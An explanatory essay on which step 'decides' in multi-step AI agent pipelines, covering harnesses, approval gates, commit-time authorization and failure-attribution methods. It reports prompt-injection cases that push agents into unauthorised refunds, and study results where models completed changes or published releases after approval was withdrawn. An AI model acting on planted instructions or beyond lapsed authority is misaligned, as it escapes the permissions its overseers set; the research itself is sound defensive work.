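# Which Step Makes the Decision in a Multi-Step AI Agent Pipeline

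## How an agent pipeline turns a request into an outcome

An AI agent pipeline is software that takes a request, often a single sentence from a customer or employee, through a series of steps to a result in the outside world, such as a payment, a sent message or a changed file. A language model chooses many of the steps. Other models may do parts of the work, ordinary programs carry out the actions, and people sometimes approve an action before it happens.

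When a pipeline does something it should not have done, such as sending a wrong payment, people may disagree about which step made the decision. An engineer may point to the last step before the money moved, an investigator to an earlier error that settled the outcome, and a manager to the employee who authorised the payment. A sceptic may say that no single step made the decision. These views lead to different choices about where to put checks, keep records and assign blame. Comparing them requires knowing what the steps are and what passes between them.

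### Models, harnesses and tools

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* contrasts a chatbot, which answers a question, with an agent, which plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats this until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

The model only produces output for other software to use. One kind of output is a tool call, which names an operation and its inputs in a fixed format, for example a refund and an order number. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything on its own. The surrounding program sends it the conversation and a list of available tools, and the model replies with a tool call. The program runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats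 until the model gives a final answer or stops for another reason, such as a length limit. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic instead runs the operation on its own servers, and the customer's program usually sees the call only after the result is in. A company can leave such a tool switched off, but it usually cannot inspect each call before the operation runs.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, places the harness between the model and the files, databases and websites that the agent acts on. According to Liu, one design question for the harness is "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" For example, a refund call is a proposed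 action, and it is only text until the harness passes it on.

Liu also distinguishes two ways of building these systems, which differ in who decides the sequence of steps. In a workflow, developers write the sequence in code and the model fills in certain parts. In a harness-style agent, developers write only the conditions under which the model may choose its own sequence. Many production systems combine the two. If a workflow's code always issues a refund after an "eligible" result, a developer made that choice, perhaps months before the customer wrote in. If the model picks its own steps, it chooses during the run to go from the check to the refund.

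A run is one execution of a pipeline, from request to end. A step is one action that a model, tool or person takes during a run. An effect is a change outside the agent's working state, and effects are what people usually care about.

### From request to effect

An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. In Anthropic's software for building agents, a subagent normally receives nothing from the main agent's conversation except the instructions the main agent writes for it, and it returns only its final message. This keeps the main conversation short, since a subagent can read dozens of files and return a paragraph. It also means the main agent receives a conclusion without the material behind it.

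Before a proposed action takes effect, the run may reach an approval gate, where it stops until a person or an automated check allows it to continue. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the usual mechanism. When the model calls a tool that needs approval, the harness records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns a list of pending approvals with a saved copy of the run's state. After someone approves or rejects the call, possibly much later, the same run resumes from the saved state.

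Every gate needs a rule for which calls to stop, and the developers who write that rule choose which actions a person reviews. In OpenAI's sample code for a similar toolkit, which is only an illustration, every order cancellation needs approval, but an email needs it only if the subject line contains the word "refund". An email with the subject "Your money back" would go out without review.

Approval is also narrower than authorization, which is a recorded permission for a given effect with its scope and conditions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of security mechanisms, describes an authorization as a grant that delegates part of a user's authority to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation that permits one sensitive operation or widens the grant. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant prepares a report from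 approved records and sends it to a named recipient. Permission to read the records does not include permission to pass them to an outside processing service. A queued message may also go out after the recipient's contact details have changed or the reviewer has withdrawn approval.

The usual order is request, plan, delegation, proposed action, approval, execution and effect. Real runs skip some of these stages and return to others, because the agent revises its plan as results arrive. The commit boundary is the last point at which the system can still withhold the effect. It comes near the end, often between approval and execution, but it can fall later if the action waits in a queue where someone can still cancel it.

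Some products ask for approval much earlier, before the agent takes any action. Anthropic observes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions. Its programming agent, Claude Code, therefore offers a mode in which the user reviews, edits and accepts the whole plan first, and can still interrupt the work later. This directs the user's attention to the overall plan rather than to single actions, and Anthropic finds that the overall plan is where users most want to exercise judgement.

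### A refund that should not have happened

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service pipeline, and a customer asks for a refund on a purchase that is too old to qualify.

1. The agent reads the complaint.
2. It plans to check whether the purchase is eligible and then to refund it.
3. A subagent looks up the order, misreads the purchase date and reports "eligible".
4. The agent drafts the refund call.
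5. An employee clicks approve.
6. The payment service pays.

The only factual error is in step 3, and every later step is reasonable given what came before it. The main agent received the word "eligible" and never saw the date. If the approval screen showed the employee only the customer's name and the amount, the employee had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Plan approval would not have helped much, because it would have come after step 2, when the plan was sound and the misreading had not happened yet. Automated checks on the pipeline's input and output would have done no better, since the complaint was ordinary and the reply came after the payment. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. For the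 refund, that would mean comparing the purchase date with the shop's rules just before the payment call. The check would have to read the date from the order record, because a check that relied on the subagent's report would repeat the subagent's mistake.

The six steps also leave out some of the judgements an agent makes. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds that recur in an agent's work, including which strategy to follow, which tool to use, whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the result meets the request, and whether to stop or escalate. In the paper's experiments, a specialised decision model called Jev made some of these judgements, one at a time, and the main model made the rest. On a set of simulated household tasks with GPT-5.4 mini as the main model, giving Jev only the choice of what to search next raised the success rate from about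 80 to about 90 per cent. On a spreadsheet task, Jev rejected an output that had correctly left some cells blank, and the main model, GPT-6.1 Sol, responded by filling them with the word "Keep" and failed. So a small judgement in the middle of a run can make the outcome better or worse. The subagent in the refund example made at least one of these judgements, though it wasn't listed as a step, when it decided that what it had read was enough.

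### Four questions in one

The distinction between choosing an action and carrying it out is older than language models. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the functions that machines can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Designers can automate each class to a different degree, from not at all to fully. In the refund pipeline, reading the complaint is acquisition, checking eligibility is analysis, drafting the refund call is selection, and paying the refund is implementation.

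That scheme puts the "decision" at step 4, where the least seems to have been at stake, because the draft followed almost automatically once the subagent had reported "eligible". The question "which step decided?" can mean at least four things, and a person who asks it may not realize which one they mean.

They may want to know when anyone could last have stopped the payment. That was after the employee's click, just before the harness sent the call to the payment service. The view that places the decision at the last step before the effect answers this question. Or they may want to know when the refund became likely. That was probably when the subagent gave its report, though this depends on how often the same pipeline, given the same order, would have read the date correctly. The relevant view here places the decision at the step that settled the outcome. They may also want to know who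 authorised the refund. The employee did, at least on paper, and the view that places the decision where a person authorises the action starts from that fact.

Who is responsible for the refund is a separate question, and the answer may not be a step in the pipeline. The shop chose to use the pipeline, a developer wrote the rule for the gate, somebody designed a screen without the purchase date on it, and an employee clicked. The view that no single step makes the decision fits this question best, because people and organisations can be responsible for an outcome even if nobody can find the point in the run where it was decided.

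A clerk at a counter reads the receipt, judges it, and hands back the cash, so the answer to all four questions is one person at nearly one moment. A pipeline divides the same work among several models, programs and people.

People sometimes disagree about the deciding step only because they are asking different questions. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides on a refund, makes the payment call and sends the customer a confirmation. Shah considers it a category error to blame the step that issued the refund, since that step followed mechanically from a decision one step earlier. This is surely right for a developer who wants to know what to repair. OpenAI's advice to guard the tool that causes the side effect is also right for someone who wants to block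 the next bad refund, whatever its cause. Shah and OpenAI could agree on every fact of the run and still focus on different steps.

Other disagreements remain even when the question is worded more carefully. If the screen never showed the date, people can still dispute whether the employee really authorised the refund, because they disagree about what authorisation requires.

Where the decision lies matters to anyone who builds or oversees a pipeline. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints" for human approval, which is hard to do without some idea of which step makes the decision. It also affects what to log, because a record of only the main agent's conversation would contain the word "eligible" but omit the date that the subagent misread. If the employee's click is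 treated as the decision, the authorization gate needs to show the employee the facts behind the refund. A gate that only guards the commit boundary can leave that check to a program. People also tend to assign responsibility to whichever step they call the decision, so if they call it the click, the employee is blamed for a date that was never on the screen.

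## The view that the decision lies at the last step before the effect

In the refund example, the last step before the effect was the harness sending the payment call. Until then, a colleague could have noticed the purchase date and stopped the refund, or the employee could have withdrawn the approval. People who place the decision at this step treat every earlier step as a proposal, because each still needed something else to happen before any money moved.

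The exact effect also becomes certain only at this point. An agent may change the amount, the recipient or the order number several times during a run, so someone who reviews a plan or a draft is judging an action that may still change. The request that reaches the commit boundary specifies a target, an operation and its content, so software can compare it field by field with what somebody permitted.

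That comparison can be made without working out what the model was trying to do. Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, argues that a language model is useful for proposing actions but poorly suited to hold final authority, since its input may contain outdated facts or instructions that an attacker planted. A check at the boundary can treat the proposal as plain data and look up the approval and the order's state in records that the model cannot alter.

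### The same line in databases

Database engineers have separated preparing a change from committing it since the 1970s. When one change affects several databases, a procedure called two-phase commit first has each database prepare its part and report whether it can go ahead. If they all report that they can, a coordinator orders them to commit. Otherwise they all discard the prepared work. The preparation may involve a lot of computation, but its results become permanent only if the coordinator gives that order.

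Two-phase commit keeps every participant waiting until the order comes, which is impractical when the services belong to different companies. A common alternative is the saga, a chain of small transactions that each take effect immediately, with further transactions to undo them if a later step fails. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide for software architects, calls one step in the chain the pivot, or point of no return. The process can back out until the pivot, after which the remaining steps must run to the end, with retries if necessary. In a travel booking, the pivot might be the purchase of a non-refundable ticket, after reversible holds on a seat and a hotel room and before the confirmation email. On this view, the deciding step can therefore fall in the middle of a run.

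Undoing a completed step is not always reliable. Microsoft warns that the transactions meant to undo earlier steps can themselves fail, and Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, consider compensation weaker than prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures. For example, a shop can ask a customer to return a refund, but it can't take back the information in an email the customer has already read.

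*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) places the boundary where the controlling system can no longer guarantee that it can cancel the operation by itself. For a card payment, that is roughly when the payment provider accepts the request, slightly after the shop's program sends it. If the program checks the approval and then sends the request, the approval can lapse in between. The paper therefore says that designers should not describe a check just before an outside call as part of the commit.

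### Commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization for agent systems, where an agent commonly reads an approval, prepares a request, and commits it some time later. Suppose an agent prepares a software release, and someone then revokes the release's only approval. If the agent checks only whether the software or its destination has changed, it will find no change and complete the release, even though nobody's permission covers it any more.

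To prevent this, Santos-Grueiro requires a complete justification for the exact effect at the moment of commit. It has five parts, given here with examples from the refund pipeline:

- **A live grant.** Someone entitled to do so has permitted this effect and has not withdrawn the permission.
- **Current premises.** The outside facts behind the permission still hold. For example, the order record is still the version that the employee approved.
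- **Ready dependencies.** Anything that had to finish first, such as a second employee's review, has finished.
- **An exact binding.** The request matches the permitted effect in its target, operation and content, so approval of a refund on one order cannot pay for another.
- **An eligible path.** Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of work that produced the request.

A policy can omit the premises, dependencies or path where they don't matter, but it must always require a grant and a binding. The service that owns each fact supplies the evidence for it. For instance, an approval service confirms the grant, and the order database confirms the record's version. The agent can carry justification identifiers from step to step, but it cannot create or alter the evidence.

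A single justification must satisfy all the requirements. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. Someone then edits the ticket, which moves to version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for the change at version 8 and later withdraws it, but leaves approval 3 in place. A gate that checks each requirement separately will find a live grant from approval 3 and a premise from approval 4 that matches the ticket's current version. Both pieces of evidence are genuine and up to date, so the gate allows the change. But no live approval covers it, because approval 3 was for version 7 and approval 4 was withdrawn.

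The faulty gate allows a different justification to satisfy each part (∀ part ∃ J), whereas commit-time authorization requires a single justification that satisfies every part (∃ J ∀ part). To enforce this, each piece of evidence is labeled with the justification it belongs to, and the gate rejects combinations from different justifications. The rule can also help the agent. If approval 4 were still live, the change could go ahead even though approval 3 was out of date. Santos-Grueiro demonstrates the pooling error only in constructed cases, so it is a known weakness of separate checks but not a documented cause of incidents.

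The timing of the check matters as much as its content. Santos-Grueiro's software, CommitGate, makes a preliminary check, and the service that holds the data then repeats the check in the same indivisible operation as the write. In tests on three small services, an ordinary recheck of the data let through all three cases in which authority disappeared after the preliminary check, while the indivisible check stopped all three.

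Checking approval and writing data in a single indivisible step is harder when one service holds the approval and another holds the data. CommitGate uses a single-use reservation for the exact effect, which the approval service issues and the write uses up. The reservation expires after a set time, but until then it can stay valid even if the approval is withdrawn. The check therefore shows only that the authority was current within a short window before the write. Computer-checked proofs establish that every recorded commit has a complete justification, provided that all writes pass through the check and that the check and the write are one step. That justification can still be inadequate if the policy fails to name a relevant fact.

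### What happens without the check

Some of the evidence comes from 17 security advisories collected by Santos-Grueiro, in which vendors describe flaws they have fixed in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product executed, although nothing had changed between approval and execution. One Cursor dialog, for example, showed a command but hid its arguments. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change. For example, if someone rewrote a script after an OpenClaw user had approved it, OpenClaw would run the new content.

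Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they show that these failures occur in real products but not how common they are. They only partly support the last-step view, because in seven cases the vendor's fix expanded what the approval recorded or what the approver saw. A stricter final check would have helped little in those cases if it had compared the request with the same incomplete record.

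A second study tested whether models notice that their authority has changed. Five models carried out 18 tasks on local services. Their instructions permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received no signal, a factual notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without authority.

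| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter blocked many of the requests. For 22 of the 36 changes, the agent's ordinary tools could not have revealed the problem, so any task completed without a signal was necessarily unauthorised. The other 14 changes are better evidence about the models, because the agents could have discovered them by reading the data again. GPT-5.6 Sol still completed eight of those tasks without authority, and Gemma completed 13. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of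 36 runs.

Informing the model better isn't enough without guarding the boundary, even though the notices show that the stronger models follow the rule when they know the facts. In LangChain, a widely used agent framework, the model requests a write, the run pauses for approval, and the write goes ahead when the run resumes, without the facts being checked again. When test scripts changed those facts before the write, all 28 writes that had reached this point went through without authority. CommitGate refused all 28 in matching runs. The model had no turn between the change and the write, so more careful judgement by the model could not have prevented the errors.

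In a longer test, agents built on the open-source OpenHands software fixed two old bugs in a programming library, tested their work and published it. Approval for publication was withdrawn after the agent had read it. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs without a check on the approval, and in none with the check. This result follows almost directly from the design, since a system that never checks an approval cannot respond to its withdrawal. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. They published to a separately approved test site in 11 of 12 runs, as their instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. None had looked up the approval's status before first trying to publish. The code passed its tests even in the unauthorised releases, so a measure of task success would have counted them as successes.

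Compared with a simpler program that checked the same evidence, CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of about 50 milliseconds. These figures do not include the time the simpler check already takes. Competition for the same record can be a larger problem. When sixteen workers tried to change one record at once, one write succeeded and made the other fifteen approvals out of date.

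### Checking a whole task before it commits

Commit-time authorization examines one effect at a time. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon* that this can be too narrow. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message to a company chat channel. Each call is reasonable by itself, but material derived from the secret ends up in the message, perhaps in a form that no longer contains the key.

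Cordon is software that groups all the steps of a delegated task into what the paper calls a semantic transaction. While the agent works, Cordon applies its file changes to a shadow copy of the workspace and holds outgoing actions in an outbox. It also keeps a lineage graph, which records the earlier results that each result, file change or outgoing action drew on. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon checks the whole transaction against the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy. If everything passes, it makes the file changes permanent and releases the outgoing actions; otherwise, it discards the changes and blocks the actions.

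Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Imitations of existing defences, such as prompt filters, tool-call rules and sandboxes, stopped 14 before the commit and detected another five too late. Cordon stopped all 45. The team built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is meant to catch and simplified the competing defences, so the results show that the design does its intended job but are weaker evidence of how it would handle other risks.

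Mean task time, including the wait for approval, rose moderately, from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, when the test approved every request. It fell to 23.6 seconds when the test rejected risky requests, because rejected tasks ended sooner. On two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent did about as well as before.

### A gate before writing and before giving up

*Think Before You Act* (2026) puts the gate inside the agent's loop. Its system, JevAct, uses Kev, an open-source decision model that, like Jev, answers fixed questions with probabilities. Before deployment, a language model turns a company's policy into yes/no questions and small programs. During operation, a *write gate* runs before every call that would change data. The programs check facts in the records, such as dates and amounts, and Kev answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer confirmed the change. If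 any check fails, JevAct discards the call and sends the agent feedback so that it can try again.

A *hand-off check* runs when the agent is about to transfer the customer to a person or tell them nothing more can be done. It looks for troubleshooting steps the agent has not tried. Giving up may leave every record unchanged, but it may also be the most important thing the agent does for the customer, so it makes sense to guard it like a write.

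The results depend on the task. On simulated telephone support, where agents often gave up too early, all eight models increased the share of tasks they solved in all three attempts, with Claude Opus 4.6 rising from 39.5 to 80.7 per cent. On airline bookings, which used only the write gate, four of six models improved on this measure and two got worse. The telephone-support gain also disappeared when a different model played the customer.

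It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the gate's judgement. In a single trial on the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50 per cent of the time without a gate, 68 per cent with only the programs and 72 per cent with the full write gate. Sending back every write once, whether or not it was wrong, gave no improvement. For gpt-oss-120b, doing so helped as much as the full gate, which suggests that this model benefited mainly from a second chance.

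JevAct also does not control the commit boundary in the strict sense, because after two rejected writes or one rejected hand-off, the agent's next proposal goes ahead unchecked. Its designers chose this so that a check could never block the agent indefinitely, but it lets a persistent mistake through.

Even a gate that never gave way would miss many errors. In a set of 260 airline calls that the researchers had labelled as right or wrong, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the gate's questions. The questions covered the airline's policy, and these 42 calls complied with it but weren't what the customer had asked for.

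### Histories that look alike

Chen and colleagues describe this weakness formally. Let *H* be the full history of a run, including everything the agent read, every result and every approval. A gate *M* works from only part of it, which they call the projection π<sub>M</sub>(*H*). Two histories are indistinguishable to the gate when their projections are equal:

*H* ≡<sub>M</sub> *H′* if and only if π<sub>M</sub>(*H*) = π<sub>M</sub>(*H′*)

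If *H* breaks the rules, *H′* follows them, and their projections are equal, the gate cannot reliably block the effect of *H* while allowing that of *H′*. A better model or a stricter threshold doesn't help, because the gate never receives the information that distinguishes the two cases.

The refund fits this description. In one run, the purchase is ten days old and the subagent correctly reports "eligible". In another, the purchase is two years old, but the subagent misreads the date and still reports "eligible". Both runs end with the same click from the employee and the same payment call for the same amount. Commit-time authorization would pass both if the shop's policy required only a live approval and an exact match. The approval in the second run is a mistake, even though it is real, current and for exactly this refund.

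When somebody approves an action, Shu's system issues a single-use token tied to that action and to selected security facts, which the system looks up again at the commit. In a test that changed these facts between approval and commit, the system blocked all 4,403 commits that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 valid ones. A check made only at approval let every invalid commit through.

The system did much worse on a broader set of attacks written by another team, letting through 25 per cent of the invalid effects, mostly because they depended on facts that the token did not cover, such as where a piece of data had come from. Shu reports that a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's approach let through 44.5 per cent on the same tests, though Santos-Grueiro objects that it used a different policy and point of enforcement. CONTINUITY, a system that passes security information from component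 to component, let through none, but its own developers had designed the test set. When Santos-Grueiro ran CONTINUITY on the ticket problem, it applied an approval given at version 7 to a ticket at version 8.

Shu also tested the boundary check on a standard benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. The attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time both with and without the check. The check establishes that an approved action is still valid, so it cannot help if the system approved a bad action in the first place.

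### Effects that never reach the gate

The view also assumes that every effect must pass through the gate. Cordon's guarantees cover only actions its software can observe, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unsupported plugins and tools with hidden side effects may fall outside these guarantees. A gate in the customer's program usually comes too late for tools Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search.

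Sending a request can be an effect in itself. If an agent puts a patient's name and diagnosis into a search query, it discloses them when it sends the query, even if it never uses the answer. A later gate on the final report cannot undo this. Zhou and Zhang note that withdrawing access can block future reads but cannot take back information that a recipient already has. They argue that each point where data passes to another party needs its own authorization. A run may therefore have dozens of commit boundaries, many of them at steps that look like preparation.

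Sometimes nobody knows whether an effect has happened. Zhu and Wang describe two agents, A and B, that together may make two payments. B makes one. A sends the other, but the reply gets lost, so the software treats the payment as failed and returns the allowance. B uses it for another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, making three. Zhu and Wang propose keeping the allowance reserved until there is proof of the outcome. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) similarly separates a refusal, after which nothing has happened, from an unknown result, after which the agent has to find out what became of the original request before it submits a new one.

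### Carrying earlier evidence to the gate

Defenders of the last-step view can answer much of this by giving the gate more of the history. Cordon's lineage graph does this for the secret key by linking the chat message to the log the agent derived it from. *APEX* (2026) proves more generally that the user's task authorises every committed effect if a gate checks each effect beforehand and the system preserves both the task's rules and the history needed to apply them. The proof also assumes that those rules correctly state what the task permits.

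Preserving the history is difficult. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examines agents that summarise long conversations to save space. Some checks use the user's request to decide what to allow, and treat all of its text as the user's own words. A summary can mix in words that an attacker planted, and the check may then allow a recipient it had refused before. Cordon relies less on such text because it stores its links between results outside the model's conversation, where a paraphrase cannot erase them.

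Restrictions can also disappear between components. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that allows the agent to send mail in general. If the mail service receives only this credential, it will accept a message to anyone, even after checking the credential properly.

For the refund, the shop can fix this fairly simply by making the purchase date in the order record a required premise. This would also make the log better, since the record of the commit could include the date as well as the approval. But somebody has to foresee that the date matters, so part of the responsibility moves from the employee who approved the refund to whoever wrote the gate's policy.

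Other judgements are harder to reduce to a fact in a database. Suppose the shop also refunds old purchases if the product was faulty, and the agent has to decide whether it was from photographs and a long exchange with the customer. The gate could confirm that the agent had looked at the photographs and reached a conclusion, but to check that conclusion, it would have to judge the same evidence again. If it doesn't, it can still block the payment, but it relies on the agent's earlier judgement about whether the customer deserves the money.

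## The view that the decision lies at the step that settled the outcome

People who hold the second view place the decision at the earlier judgement that a final gate has to rely on. Once that judgement is made, the outcome is more or less settled. In the refund example, the judgement is the subagent's report.

On this view, the step that performs a harmful action usually only carries out a choice made at an earlier step. A check at the end can still prevent the harm, but it rarely makes the task succeed, because by then the agent has spent most of its effort on the wrong course.

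Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found this pattern in 1,184 failed runs by coding agents using seven models from 2025. Annotators marked three steps in each run: the error that determined the failure, the point after which the agent never recovered (lock-in), and the first visible sign of trouble. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. In one run, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, and the command failed without an error message. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and nothing looked wrong until it tried to save the work at step 23. In 28 per cent of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its remaining steps on checks that could no longer change the outcome. However, the annotators identified lock-in in hindsight, and an agent that did not recover might have done so on another attempt.

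Interventions give more direct evidence. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, replayed 536 failed runs up to a chosen step and let the system continue live from there. Intervening at the last step repaired 1.31 per cent of the failures, compared with 3.73 per cent at a random step and 20.15 per cent at a step that a monitor had flagged as suspicious. But only in the flagged condition, the system also received advice about what to fix, which accounts for an unknown part of the gain.

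### The earliest error that made the difference

The standard definition of the step at fault comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, who call it the decisive error. Let *τ* be a run, and let *Z*(*τ*) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent *i* made a mistake at step *t*. Replace its action with a correct one, leave everything before step *t* unchanged, and let the run continue. Call the new run *τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>. The mistake is a decisive error if

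*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*<sup>(*i*,*t*)</sup>) = 0,

which means that correcting it turns failure into success. If several mistakes meet this condition, the definition selects the earliest.

The definition depends heavily on what "continue" means. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted so that they are correct too. Taken literally, this counts too many errors as decisive. Suppose a run contains a harmless slip at step 2 and a fatal error at step 9. If correcting the slip also makes every later action correct, the run succeeds, and the slip counts as decisive. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, avoid this by having the system itself continue from the corrected step. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) does the same in its definition, where an imaginary oracle supplies the ideal action and the same agents then continue.

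All these versions require someone to know what the correct action would have been. People can also disagree about which actions were mistakes. In the refund run, the subagent's misreading clearly was one. But if the main agent had told the subagent to return only a verdict, without the purchase date, that instruction might also count as a mistake. Correcting it might have let the main agent notice the old date, in which case the earliest decisive error would be at step 2 instead of step 3.

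### Letting the agent choose again

Shah built the software Causal Agent Replay for cases like the planted refund instruction. It estimates what would have happened if the agent had chosen again, so it does not need a correct action.

The software treats a run as a causal model, in which each element results from earlier ones and an experimenter can change one element to see what follows. Before step *k*, the agent is in a state *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, which contains its instructions, its tool descriptions and all the messages so far. The model draws an action *a*<sub>*k*</sub> from the probabilities it assigns to possible actions in that state, and a tool returns a result *o*<sub>*k*</sub>. At the end, a rule written by the user scores the outcome *y*, for example as 1 for a wrong refund and 0 otherwise. Measuring the influence of step *k* then works as follows:

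1. Restore the exact state before step *k*, with every earlier action as it was.
2. Ask the same model for a new action at step *k*, without changing anything else.
3. Let the agent continue from the new action to the end of the run.
4. Repeat this many times and count the bad outcomes.
5. Subtract the share of bad outcomes from 1, the score of the original failed run. The difference is the effect of step *k*.

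The repetition matters because an agent's results vary between runs. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each under the same settings, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. A single successful rerun is therefore weak evidence that the redrawn step caused the original failure. Shah reports a confidence interval for each effect, a range of values compatible with the reruns.

The method has a confound, because redrawing an early step also redraws every later step. An irrelevant early step can seem important because redrawing it also reruns the later step that matters, which may go right this time. The size of an effect therefore cannot identify the deciding step.

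Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last step where choosing again would still measurably change the outcome. Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process whose middle step was known to be pivotal. The software found that step, and choosing again at the step after it had no significant effect. This confirms that the calculation works in a simple case with a known answer.

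### The refund, rerun 600 times

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the shop reruns the refund 100 times from each of its six steps, with a simulated payment service so that no money moves. To rerun step 5, the shop shows an employee the same approval screen again.

| Rerun from | Wrong refunds out of 100 | Effect of choosing again (percentage points) | Rise in risk after this step (percentage points) |
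|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the complaint | 10 | 90 | 2 |
| 2. Agent makes the plan | 12 | 88 | 3 |
| 3. Subagent reports "eligible" | 15 | 85 | 65 |
| 4. Agent drafts the refund | 80 | 20 | 15 |
| 5. Employee approves | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| 6. Payment service pays | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The confound appears in the third column. Step 1 has the largest effect, although the agent read the complaint correctly. A rerun from step 1 usually avoids the refund only because the subagent reads the date again.

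The last column compares neighbouring rows, which removes most of this problem. A rerun from step 3 generates the subagent's report again, while a rerun from step 4 keeps the misreading. The largest jump in the share of wrong refunds, from 15 to 80 per cent, is between these two reruns and so follows step 3.

The point of commitment is step 5. Of the 100 employees who saw the screen again, five refused the refund. The 95 per cent bootstrap interval for the effect, which Shah's software calculates by repeatedly resampling the results, is roughly 1 to 10 percentage points, which excludes zero. Every rerun from step 6 ended in the refund.

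Now suppose the shop reruns the pipeline only 20 times from each step. From step 4, 16 reruns end in a wrong refund, and the interval for the effect still excludes zero. From step 5, all 20 do, which would happen about 36 per cent of the time if the true rate were 95 per cent. The measured effect of step 5 is then zero, and the point of commitment moves back to step 4. Even without such a result, the shop would almost never detect the influence of step 5 with 20 reruns, because the bootstrap interval excludes zero only if at least four of them avoid the refund.

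So the point of commitment depends partly on how many reruns are possible. With enough reruns, it moves to the last step that has any chance, however small, of preventing the outcome. In this example, that step is the employee's click just before the commit boundary, which is close to where the last-step view would place the decision.

### Different meanings of "settled"

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, offer a more stable measure of when a run is lost. They write *V*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>) for the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the history *h*<sub>*t*</sub>, which contains everything up to and including step *t*. The drop at step *t* is

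Δ<sub>*t*</sub> = *V*(*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) − *V*(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>).

They call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. Their point of no return is the earliest step after which the upper confidence bound on the chance of success stays at or below 15 per cent. In the refund example, the point of no return is step 4. After that step, the chance of avoiding the wrong refund is 5 per cent, with an upper bound of about 10 per cent. With only 20 reruns, the upper bound would be about 12 per cent, so the point of no return would still be step 4.

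One run can therefore have several deciding steps:

| Definition | What it identifies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest decisive error | The first mistake whose correction would have prevented the failure | Step 3, or step 2 if the instruction was a mistake |
| Largest jump | The step that changed the chance of failure most | Step 3 |
| Point of no return | The step after which success stayed unlikely | Step 4 |
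| Point of commitment | The last step at which choosing again still helped measurably | Step 5 |

The possible mistake at step 2 shows why the earliest error and the largest jump in risk can fall at different steps. The risk rises by only 3 percentage points after step 2, because the agent usually writes much the same instruction when it chooses again. Redrawing a step measures how much the outcome depended on that particular choice, so it doesn't detect a mistake that the agent makes every time, even if correcting it would have prevented the failure. Shen and colleagues accept this limit. They measure each action against the agent's own average behaviour, and if an agent succeeds on a task in no more than one attempt in eight, they treat the task as lost from the start.

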